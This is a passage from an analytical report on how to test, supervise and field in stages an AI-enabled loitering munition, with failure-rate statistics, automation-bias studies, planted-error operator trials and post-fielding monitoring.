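The zero-failure bound also depends on the trials having the same mix of conditions as real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) expresses the overall failure rate as the sum of the failure rates in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs.

Suppose a munition completes 299 test searches over dry ground without an error, which supports an upper limit of 1 percent on its error rate there. But 10 percent of real searches will take place over snow, where nobody has tested it. Without other evidence, its error rate over snow could be anything up to 100 percent. The upper limit on its overall error rate is therefore 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent, or nearly 11 percent. More tests over dry ground cannot bring the overall limit below 10 percent.

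Even 20 trials over snow, if all were free of errors, would put the upper limit on the error rate there at 14 percent and sharply lower the overall limit, to about 2.3 percent. Each limit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 90 percent, not 95. A programme with 20 flights left should therefore use them over snow.

Zhao and colleagues point out that test coverage does not measure the remaining risk. Even if testers try every combination of vehicle type, weather and terrain, the coverage does not show how often the system still fails or how common each combination is in use. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A team could fix dozens of such faults and barely change the failure rate.

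Neither deliberately chosen scenarios nor random sampling from real use is always better at improving safety. Suppose the recogniser's only serious fault appears over snow. Testers who split their searches equally between snow and dry ground will probably find it sooner than testers who sample randomly from real use and fly over snow only 10 percent of the time. If the fault appears over dry ground, random sampling will probably find it first. Programmes can use both methods, as long as they weight the results by each condition's share of real use when they calculate the overall limit.

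### Software that changes after the test

Failure-free trials, like combat records, apply to only one version of the software, so retraining the recogniser can reset the count to zero. Retraining often follows a failure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that redesigning a car after a fatal crash could make the earlier fatality data obsolete.

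Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passed test. Suppose a programme tests ten versions of a munition, each on 299 new searches, and every version has a true error rate of 1 percent. Each version has only a 5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. If the file contains only the successful test, the fielding authority cannot tell from it whether earlier versions failed. The authority should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one it is asked to approve.

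### What earlier evidence can add

The zero-failure bound leaves out what people knew before the trials, such as results from simulation or a design review. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. Assessors start with a prior, a statement of how likely they think different error rates are, and update it with the test results. An ordinary prior covers every possible rate, and few assessors could justify that much detail. When a test produces no failures, those details can strongly affect the answer.

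Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, assessors choose a strict engineering goal, ε, and state their confidence, θ, that the system already meets it. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the required limit, p, that is consistent with that statement. To get this lowest value, they assume that a good system only just meets the goal and that a bad one is only just worse than the limit, since a barely bad system is the hardest to catch. After n clean trials:

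confidence that the error rate is within the limit = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the munition may make a wrong attack in no more than 1 percent of searches, and its developers aimed for one in 10,000. The prior then strongly affects how many searches without a wrong attack are needed for 95 percent confidence that the munition meets the limit.

| Confidence before the trials that the munition meets the goal | Clean searches needed |
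|---|---|
| 10 percent | 517 |
| 50 percent | 296 |
| 90 percent | 76 |

One objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. If assessors start out 90 percent confident that the system meets the goal, 76 clean searches raise their confidence to 95 percent. Without the prior, those searches would leave a limit of 3.9 percent on the failure rate. The method also cannot support a limit stricter than the goal, however many clean trials there are, because the assessors have not specified how likely such low rates are.

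One of the method's developers answered a related point in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence people already have. This is a fair reply for a car with a simple emergency system that engineers have checked by established methods, but it is less convincing for a recogniser that learned from images. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be sound after long use. But military AI has little history of long use, which is why assessors need the prior. In 2025, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still called the choice of suitable priors for self-driving cars an open problem.

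The method is still useful if people outside the programme write down the prior before the trials and report results for several priors, as in the table. A fielding authority could then see that the munition passes after 76 searches only for someone who was already nearly convinced that it met the requirement.

The same approach can carry some evidence from one version to the next. Suppose assessors started with the 90 percent prior for version 4 of the munition, which then passed 76 searches. Under Zhao, Salako and colleagues' formula for two versions, assessors who are 99 percent sure that version 5 is no worse need about 20 more clean searches. If they are only 80 percent sure, they need about 192, which is more than version 4 needed, because the strong prior was about version 4 and they know much less about version 5.

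Assessors may also doubt the trials themselves. Salako and Zhao found that if assessors allow some chance that results are positively correlated, a long record without failures can eventually reduce their confidence. Suppose they give the munition a 70 percent chance of being good, with one wrong attack in 10,000 searches, a 25 percent chance of being bad, with one in 100, and a 5 percent chance of being bad but tested under conditions so easy that it never fails. After 1,000 searches without a wrong attack, their confidence that the munition is good rises from 70 to 93 percent. After 30,000, it falls to 41 percent, because even a good munition would probably have made a few wrong attacks by then, while a bad one in easy tests would have made none.

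Many programmes could simulate 30,000 searches, though few could fly that many. If a system makes no errors across that many simulated searches, there is good reason to check whether the simulation is realistic.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. The zero-failure formula gives the same number. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour.

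That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for components. At that level, the munition would need only 69 clean searches to support a 1 percent limit. A limit therefore means little unless testers state the confidence level with it.

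*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula for zero failures. It also matters little for the 8.8-billion-mile figure, because 96 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well.

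Conservative Bayesian inference lowers the requirement to 69 million fatality-free miles if assessors are already 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. If they are only 10 percent confident, the requirement rises to 476 million. For a stricter limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, with 90 percent prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from roughly 190 million miles to 3.9 billion. The increase is so large because the method has to allow for the possibility that a good car would be almost perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

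Engineers of critical software have faced the same problem for decades. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the target for the main software-based protection system was no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The target for a separate hardwired system was one in 10,000. To show a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence, testers would need about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in 10,000, they would need about 46,000. Automated tests can run this many demands, and because there was a second system, safety did not depend on the software alone.

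Showing that the munition makes at most one wrong strike in 1,000 searches takes thousands of trials, not hundreds of millions. That is closer to the number needed for the power station than for the car, so the mileage figures don't prove that testing a weapon is hopeless.

In other ways, the comparison makes weapons look easier to test than they are. Carmakers have a human benchmark in road death rates, but no public figure shows how often soldiers mistake buses for armoured vehicles in comparable strikes. Cars also face no enemy that adapts to them. Backup systems help cars more, because a car can brake for any obstacle without identifying it. A simple backup could keep the munition inside its preset area but could not stop it from mistaking a bus for a tank, the error testers most need to limit.

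### More trials, a narrower claim or a declared gap

Suppose the munition's testers have finished their 300 searches at 10 sites without a wrong attack, and none of the sites had snow. With the correction for similar trials, the upper limit on the wrong-attack rate over dry ground is 6.6 percent. If 10 percent of real searches will be over snow, where the tests can't rule out a wrong attack every time, the overall limit is about 16 percent, compared with the 0.1 percent the developers wanted to claim.

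More trials would help most over snow and at new sites. But testers would need about 5,400 clean searches at nearly 1,100 sites to reach 0.1 percent, assuming five searches per site and the same correlation. Captive flights could make that many searches affordable, though they would not test the dive.

The developers could narrow the claim by removing snow from the operating envelope. This would return the limit to 6.6 percent but no lower, because excluding untested conditions adds no evidence about the tested ones. The limit could rise if the new envelope also excluded some of the 10 sites, since trials there would no longer count. The developers could also claim a weaker limit, such as 7 percent, and let the fielding authority decide whether any mission justifies it.

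If there is no time for more trials and the mission includes snow, the testers can report the gap in the evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, with space next to each claim to record reasons to doubt it, such as insufficient test coverage. They consider how to turn such doubts into a single number a research topic, so many entries will be in words. For the munition, the entry could state that the trials support a limit of 6.6 percent on dry ground and no limit over snow. If the file contained only "300 trials, no failures", the authority could not tell that a munition striking the wrong vehicle once in 20 searches would have had about a one-in-ten chance of producing the same record.

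## Testing whether a human can control the system

A munition whose software picks the wrong vehicle once in 20 searches might still be acceptable if a person reliably caught the mistake before the munition dived. Officials often offer human control as reassurance. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". But a person with an approval button may lack the time, information or authority to use it well. Testers can measure how often mistakes get past that person, just as they measure how often the software makes them.

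### What each role requires

A person can start each action, approve actions that software proposes, watch the system and stop it if necessary, or set limits before it begins. These roles make different demands on the person, and they differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Role | Time | Information | Authority | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting each action | Enough to find and identify a target | A live view of the area | To choose the target | No attack |
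| Approving | Enough to check the proposal | The evidence behind the proposal | To refuse it | No attack |
| Monitoring and stopping | Enough to notice an error and send a command before impact | What the system is about to do | To stop it without asking a superior | The attack goes ahead |
| Setting limits in advance | Hours or days before launch | Who will be in the area, and where the software tends to fail | To restrict or cancel the launch | The weapon keeps to the limits already loaded |

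Suppose radio traffic keeps an operator from responding to one in ten of the attacks a munition proposes. If the munition needs approval, the unit loses some chances to hit tanks. If it attacks unless someone stops it, it hits any bus among the targets in those unanswered proposals.

The operator also has to know what each command does. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, after Patriot's first friendly shootdown in 2003, the Army tried to restore human control by keeping launchers on standby. The second shootdown happened when an officer ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

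Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require any particular one of these roles. Once the invented munition loses its radio link, nobody can approve or stop an attack, so the only human control is the limits that people set before launch.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 reportedly anticipates that humans will move from starting actions to monitoring them. The doctrine is unpublished, and what outsiders know of it comes from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it. NDTV carries the fullest version of their report, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* is an earlier version, so the two are not independent sources.

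According to Bloomberg, the doctrine describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Moving directly from humans initiating actions to humans monitoring them would skip the stage in which a human must approve each action the AI proposes. Without that requirement, an attack would go ahead if the operator wasn't paying attention.

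These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they do not require units to change anything now. Bloomberg's quotations also don't make clear which actions the AI would initiate. Software that turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious vehicle is far less worrying than software that starts a strike. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may be true today even if the doctrine anticipates something else.

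The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that use AI but does not supply them. The law doesn't supply them either. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in making them. Units that expect to move from approving each attack to monitoring the system will need new tests of their operators, because good results at approving attacks do not show that operators can stop one in time.

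### Experiments on automation bias

The best available experiment on whether military people over-trust AI advice tested cadets rather than serving officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The researchers invited 529 cadets in May 2025 and offered them bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course's total.

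The civilians came from an earlier survey experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. It covered 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain, along with city dwellers in China and Russia. In the full sample, people were more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Automation bias also followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few people with much technical knowledge.

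Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and they could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

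In the five easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 12 percent) and civilians about 18 percent (15 to 21 percent), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Cadets switched to a wrong answer only 20 times, so their rate is uncertain, but the gap between the groups is probably too large to be due to chance.

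The cause of the gap is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they did not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, when chatbots became common.

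The experiment also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45 percent of the civilians'. These figures look too high. The advice was right only about half the time, so both groups would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many rounds in which people had already chosen the right answer and kept it.

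There is less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 conjoint experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, people compare hypothetical options whose features vary at random. The method can show which kinds of system participants say they would trust, but not how many wrong recommendations they would accept.

A survey experiment cannot provide an error rate for combat. The cadets in this one were not frightened or exhausted. They worked alone, with no commander waiting for a target, and typically finished in 12 minutes. Half of the system's advice was wrong, and any sensible unit would switch off a system that erred that often. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert.

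Combat stress could push the results in either direction. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

### Why a new system is harder to supervise

People usually learn when to trust a tool by using it and finding out when it was wrong. The first operators of a new weapon haven't had that chance. If its software is wrong in 1 percent of its proposals, an operator who sees 50 of them has a 60 percent chance of seeing no errors, and may conclude that the software doesn't make any. A colleague who happens to see an error on the first day may reject good proposals for weeks.

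Operators who have no experience with a system have to rely on what others tell them about it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched civilians. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate and relevant, but "extensively tested" could mean 400 summer flights over a desert. Operators would learn more from a list of the software's known weaknesses, such as errors involving tractors in poor light. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to provide something like this before the Pentagon awards a contract, including the uses for which the system has not been certified.

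Better software can make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Software updates cause a related problem, because an operator who has learned to look out for version 4's errors with tractors may not notice that version 5 now mistakes buses for armoured carriers.

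### Testing the operator and the software together

Testers can measure how well people supervise a system by planting errors in its output and counting how many the operators catch. Suppose the munition's developers add an approval mode for use while the radio link holds. The software marks a vehicle on the screen, and the munition attacks only if the operator accepts. To test this mode, soldiers from ordinary units watch recorded or simulated flights. The testers know what every vehicle is, and they make the software mark some buses and tractors as armoured.

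The planted errors should be rare and scattered among correct proposals, and the operators should not know how many to expect. If one proposal in five is wrong in the test, they will be far more alert than in a war where one in 50 is wrong. Testers should also include tanks that the software fails to mark, to see whether operators still search the picture for themselves. Some operators should do the task without the software's proposals, as a baseline.

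The trials should vary the number of munitions each operator handles, the time available to answer, the radio traffic and the length of the shift. For every proposal, testers should record when it appeared, when the operator answered and whether the answer could have reached the munition in time. They should count a correct rejection as a miss if it arrives after impact.

The combined error rate is then simple to calculate:

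combined error rate = software's error rate × share of its errors that operators miss

Suppose the software is wrong in 2 percent of its proposals, and the trials produce these results:

| | One munition, 15 seconds | Three munitions, 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Planted errors that operators catch | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| Wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals | 2 | 10 |
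| Correct proposals that operators reject | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| Armoured vehicles spared by mistake | 29 | 98 |

With the same software and the same people, the combined error rate is 0.2 percent in the calm condition, where each operator has one munition and 15 seconds, and 1 percent in the busy one, where each has three munitions and five seconds. Over 1,000 vehicles, that is two wrong attacks in the calm condition and ten in the busy one. If operators without the software would make five wrong attacks on the same vehicles, its proposals reduce wrong attacks in the calm condition but double them in the busy one. The fielding authority could approve the mode for one munition per operator and refuse it for three.

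The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If operators catch 36 of 40, the true rate could plausibly be from 76 to 97 percent, so the calm condition might produce nearly five wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals instead of two. The range is wider if a few operators account for most of the results, as with repeated searches at one site.

Testers also have to plant the kinds of error the software actually makes, because an image that fools the recogniser may well fool a person too. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong. Operators catch 95 percent of the 12 that are buses in plain view, but only 25 percent of the eight that are tractors under camouflage nets. About 6.6 errors per 1,000 proposals would then get through, whereas testers who planted only buses would have predicted one.

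Operators need to be tested again when the software is updated. Suppose the next version halves the number of wrong proposals to 10 per 1,000, but operators come to trust it and catch only 60 percent of them. The result would be four wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals, twice as many as before the update.

None of this applies once the munition has lost its link. To test that mode, testers should plant errors in the requests that launch planners review. They could give planners a request to search a supposedly evacuated valley, with a file that includes a recent photograph of buses bringing residents home. They would then measure how many planners cancel the launch or move the search area, and how that number changes when planners have ten requests to review instead of one. Testers could use the same method with staff who check target lists, by planting a school among the old military sites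 on a list.

### How much control the rules should require

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate delay would be exempt. The proposal's best feature is that human approval would become the default, so anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so.

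The choice of five seconds is harder to defend. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to build minimal awareness of a situation, and that more time helps noticeably up to about seven. It cites a technical report on combat identification and a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, but watching a road is quite different from deciding whether a blurred shape is a bus. The same paper says that ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdowns, is too short for an operator to assess and override a recommendation. The group concedes that five seconds is a bare minimum and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Planted-error trials at five, ten and 20 seconds would give a better figure for each weapon.

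A minimum decision time would also work poorly for the munition, because once the link fails, no operator could use the five seconds. The law would therefore either prohibit the autonomous mode or allow it only with a commander's waiver.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, prefers the Pentagon's requirement of appropriate human judgment. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security" and can even cause accidents. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer handles it more safely. This is a good argument against assuming that human control is always safer. But the Navy has long experience with these launches and notices at once when one goes wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with a new recogniser,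 so the example is weaker support for trusting automation that has no track record.

Campaigners want "meaningful human control", which suggests that the person must be able to change the outcome. Senator Adam Schiff used the phrase when he introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Güldoğan, 2026, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*). Senator Mark Kelly took a similar approach with a provision in the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). "Meaningful" is more demanding than "appropriate", but neither word has a defined measure. One official might consider control meaningful if operators catch 50 percent of errors, while another might consider that a failure. Either standard would be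 easier to enforce if each programme had to state in advance what share of errors its operators must catch, and under what conditions.

Some people doubt that any such standard can be met in fast combat. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They presented this as a danger, while the Pentagon's doctrine treats speed as a possible reason for complete autonomy.

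Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) took the title of *War Elephants* from ancient armies in which a handler steered the elephant while soldiers fought from its back. They warn that one person supervising three weapons may become overloaded, and propose that separate specialists monitor the AI models and replace any that behave oddly. If jamming cut these specialists off, AI stand-ins trained by observing them would take over, and a simple rule-based program would withdraw the weapons if something went wrong.

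Feldman and colleagues offer no experiment to support this plan. A stand-in that learned from human operators might also learn to miss the errors they miss, and it would be one more system without operational history. The rule-based program is more promising because testers could check it directly. For example, they could feed the munition conflicting readings and count how often it abandons its search.

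The argument that human approval takes too long is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Missile defence may leave no time for approval, but an analyst can spend an hour checking a building on a target list without losing the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Paul Scharre's view that for many uses a person could authorise targets without much delay. The hypothetical munition can circle, so its operator usually has time to check the target again if the link is working.

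## Fielding in stages and monitoring in use

Tests before fielding cannot show how the invented munition performs against a real enemy. To find out, the fielding authority has to let units use it and limit the harm in case the tests were misleading. The usual method is staged fielding, in which the authority first releases a system for limited use and then widens the limits as evidence accumulates.

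### How a short record can justify a short period of use

Aviation regulators face a similar problem. They expect no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which can mean a hundred million flights or more, but flight tests may provide only about a thousand. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains why regulators can reasonably approve a new type anyway. At first, the evidence only has to cover, say, six months of service by the few aircraft that airlines will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can support another six months with a larger fleet.

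Their argument also depends on how aircraft software is built. Engineers check it so thoroughly that it may contain no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail dangerously:

chance of n flights without failure = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

Suppose there is a 90 percent probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and that if it has one, it has some chance of failing on each flight. The chance of flying without a failure then stays above 90 percent, however many flights there are. Rushby and colleagues presented this reasoning as a hypothesis about how certification works and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

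Nobody can credibly claim that a recogniser trained on images will never mistake a bus for an armoured carrier. P is therefore close to zero for the munition, and a wrong attack becomes almost certain with enough use. A short record can still justify using the munition, but the authority has to keep each period of use short.

Suppose assessors start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. After r clean trials, they can average (1 − p)^n over every error rate p, giving more weight to the rates that fit the clean record. The result is simple:

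chance that the next n uses are clean = (r + 1) ÷ (r + n + 1)

| Next uses after 299 clean trials | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97 percent |
| 50 | 86 percent |
| 299 | 50 percent |
| 3,000 | 9 percent |

If the authority allows 50 uses and all are clean, a second stage of 58 uses also has an 86 percent chance of being clean. The same is true of a third stage of 68 uses and a fourth of 79, provided all earlier stages were clean. But the chance that all four stages are clean is only 54 percent, so an authority that plans all four should decide in advance what it will do after a wrong attack.

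The formula applies only while the software version and the conditions stay the same, and it assumes independent results. The 300 searches at 10 sites described earlier count as only about 44 independent ones, which would reduce the chance of 50 clean uses to about 47 percent. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence makes little difference early in a record. As clean results accumulate, however, the assumption can produce the highest confidence consistent with the assessors' prior beliefs. This complicates staged fielding, because the authority allows more use as the record grows.

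A uniform prior is also crude, since it treats an error rate of 90 percent as being as likely as one of 0.1 percent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more careful method for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance that the car will operate without failure for a fixed period ahead.

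### What to limit at each stage

In the safest first stage, the munition makes no autonomous attacks. Operators guide it as usual while the software records which vehicle it would have attacked. Testers get results on real enemy vehicles, with real camouflage and weather, and receive the video over the working radio link. Testers cannot learn from these flights how the munition behaves under jamming, but the flights take little extra effort because units would make them anyway.

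After that, the authority can allow some autonomous attacks and widen one limit at a time. If it moved the munition to a new valley and allowed new target types in the same week, nobody could easily tell which change had caused an error.

| Limit | First autonomous stage | Possible next step | Evidence needed to widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | One evacuated valley | The next valley | Captive flights there and a fresh check for civilians |
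| Target type | Tanks | Wheeled armoured vehicles | Trials among lorries, buses and fire engines |
| Number in the air | One | Four | Trials with four, and enough observers to check every strike |
| Civilians | None known to be present | Occasional traffic | Many clean encounters with civilian vehicles and a new legal review |
| Ability to abort | An operator can stop the attack | The munition attacks after losing its link | A record of what it would have hit if nobody had intervened |

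The limit on civilians deserves the most caution, because success in an empty valley is very weak evidence of how the munition will behave in a town. Suppose it makes 50 clean searches in the valley but encounters only six civilian vehicles, all abandoned. By itself, that record contains only six tests of the most important error, attacking a civilian vehicle. Under a uniform prior, the chance that it attacks the seventh is still one in eight. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method for estimating failure probabilities separately for each situation. Even without the method's mathematics, a unit can keep separate counts for lorries, buses and tractors.

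Operators who stop wrong attacks can make the software look more reliable than it is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that gives an AI agent more freedom after ten clean approvals. Ten clean results can't rule out a failure rate of about 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. They also come from use under review, but the operator needs to know how often the agent would fail without review. If an operator aborts the munition's attack on a bus, the authority should still count the attack as wrong when considering whether to let the software work alone.

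The number of munitions in use should depend partly on how quickly observers can establish what they hit. If that takes three days and units launch 20 munitions a day, they will launch about 60 more before observers find the first error. A limit of five a day would reduce that to about 15.

When the authority widens the area, it must decide how much of the old record still applies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving earlier evidence partial weight instead of keeping or discarding all of it. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, but the simpler formula shows how much the weight matters. With full weight, the 299 clean trials give an 86 percent chance of 50 clean uses in the next valley. With half weight the chance is 75 percent, and with none it is 2 percent. The authority should fix the weight before units ask for the new valley, based on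 how similar its vehicles, terrain and weather are to those in the old record.

Software companies also release new versions in stages. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "canary" stage, in which a version that has passed its tests runs with limited permissions or workload. If it fails criteria set beforehand, the previous version is restored. But the paper warns that this does not undo irreversible effects outside the software. A company loses little by restoring an earlier version of a program that summarises documents, but if version 4 of the munition hit a bus, going back to version 3 would not help the passengers. The munition should therefore be fielded first where even its worst likely error would do limited harm.

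### How to find errors nobody reports

Staged fielding works for airliners partly because people notice when one fails. With the munition, a period without reported errors may just be one in which nobody looked. For every launch, including those with an unknown outcome, units should record:

- the software version and the limits in force
- the time and place of launch, the weather, and when the link failed
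- the vehicles the software considered, with their images and scores
- the vehicle it attacked and any attempt to abort
- what observers later established, and how they established it

The munition destroys its camera on impact, so it has to transmit some of this record beforehand. It could send its last few images to a second drone outside the jammed area. Engineers can then replay the images through the software to reproduce an error, although a replay covers only the inputs the munition recorded.

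An error rate based only on strikes that happened to be filmed can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 200 launches hit the wrong vehicle and the other 190 hit the right one. Other drones film 60 percent of the correct strikes, because they are already watching the enemy's tanks, but only 20 percent of the wrong ones. The record would contain 114 correct strikes and two wrong ones, giving an error rate of 1.7 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

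A better method is to choose some launches at random beforehand and send a second drone to watch each one. Random selection removes that bias, but the sample has to be large enough. If second drones watch 40 of the 200 launches, they still have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing none of the 10 wrong attacks. Analysts should therefore also use satellite images and, because local people may know that a bus has burned long before the army does, reports from residents, hospitals and aid groups.

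Reports that an attack may have been a mistake should go directly to the fielding authority, which can suspend the approval, and to every unit using the same version. The analyst's note about the school at Minab apparently did not reach the people who could act on it. The developers also need the images, but they should not decide alone whether the attack was an error. Units have reasons to stay quiet if they might lose their weapon after a report, so someone outside the unit should compare the launch log with the incident reports. The approval should name that person, since three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

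Using the same uniform prior, one wrong attack in the first 50 uses would lower the chance that the next 50 are clean from 88 to 77 percent. The cause of the error matters more than the new percentage. If the software attacked a bus because snow covered its windows, every bus in the valley may look the same to the software the next day. The authority should suspend autonomous attacks in those conditions until engineers know what happened.

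Monitoring of decision-support software should include the recommendations that people reject. Richard and colleagues want operators to record their reasons, because near-universal approval may mean that the software has in effect taken over the decision. Agentic systems can also change during use without any update, so they suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it some of the same live inputs to see how far the fielded version has drifted. Few deployed systems now have tools to detect such drift.

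### When approval should end

An approval for the munition might cover version 4 of the software in one valley until 28 February or for 50 launches, whichever comes first. It should end early if civilians return, the enemy adopts a new disguise, or observers fail to establish what at least half of the launches hit. Missing results should also count against renewal. Richard and colleagues describe fielding as a continuing decision, with expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

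When the approval ends, units could keep using the munition under an operator's guidance and lose only its autonomous mode. This makes a strict expiry date easier to accept, because commanders would not lose the whole weapon in the middle of a battle.

Software changes such as retraining the recogniser, lowering its threshold or changing how the camera processes light should end the approval at once, but reformatting the maintenance log should not. To check whether a change affects recognition, testers can run thousands of stored images through the old and new versions. If every output is identical, the old evidence about recognition probably still applies, although testers must also check that navigation and the abort command work as before. If some outputs differ, the authority should treat the new version as a new candidate and decide how much of the old evidence to keep.

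Engineers will want to correct some faults during a stage, but a full review of each small fix could leave a dangerous version in use for weeks. Richard and colleagues suggest change-control plans, which authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. For the munition, a plan might allow engineers to raise the threshold for attack but not lower it, since raising it should lead to fewer attacks of every kind. They also suggest requiring a new approval when a system's behaviour changes, even if nobody has declared an update. For example, cameras from a new supplier could change the recogniser's input even though its code stays the same.

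### The American counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo establishing a Pentagon policy of temporary approvals for systems that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov, when tests point to "low or manageable risk", officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that operators can use a system while others complete the longer documentation. The memo does not change the rules on when operators may use these systems, according to the press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

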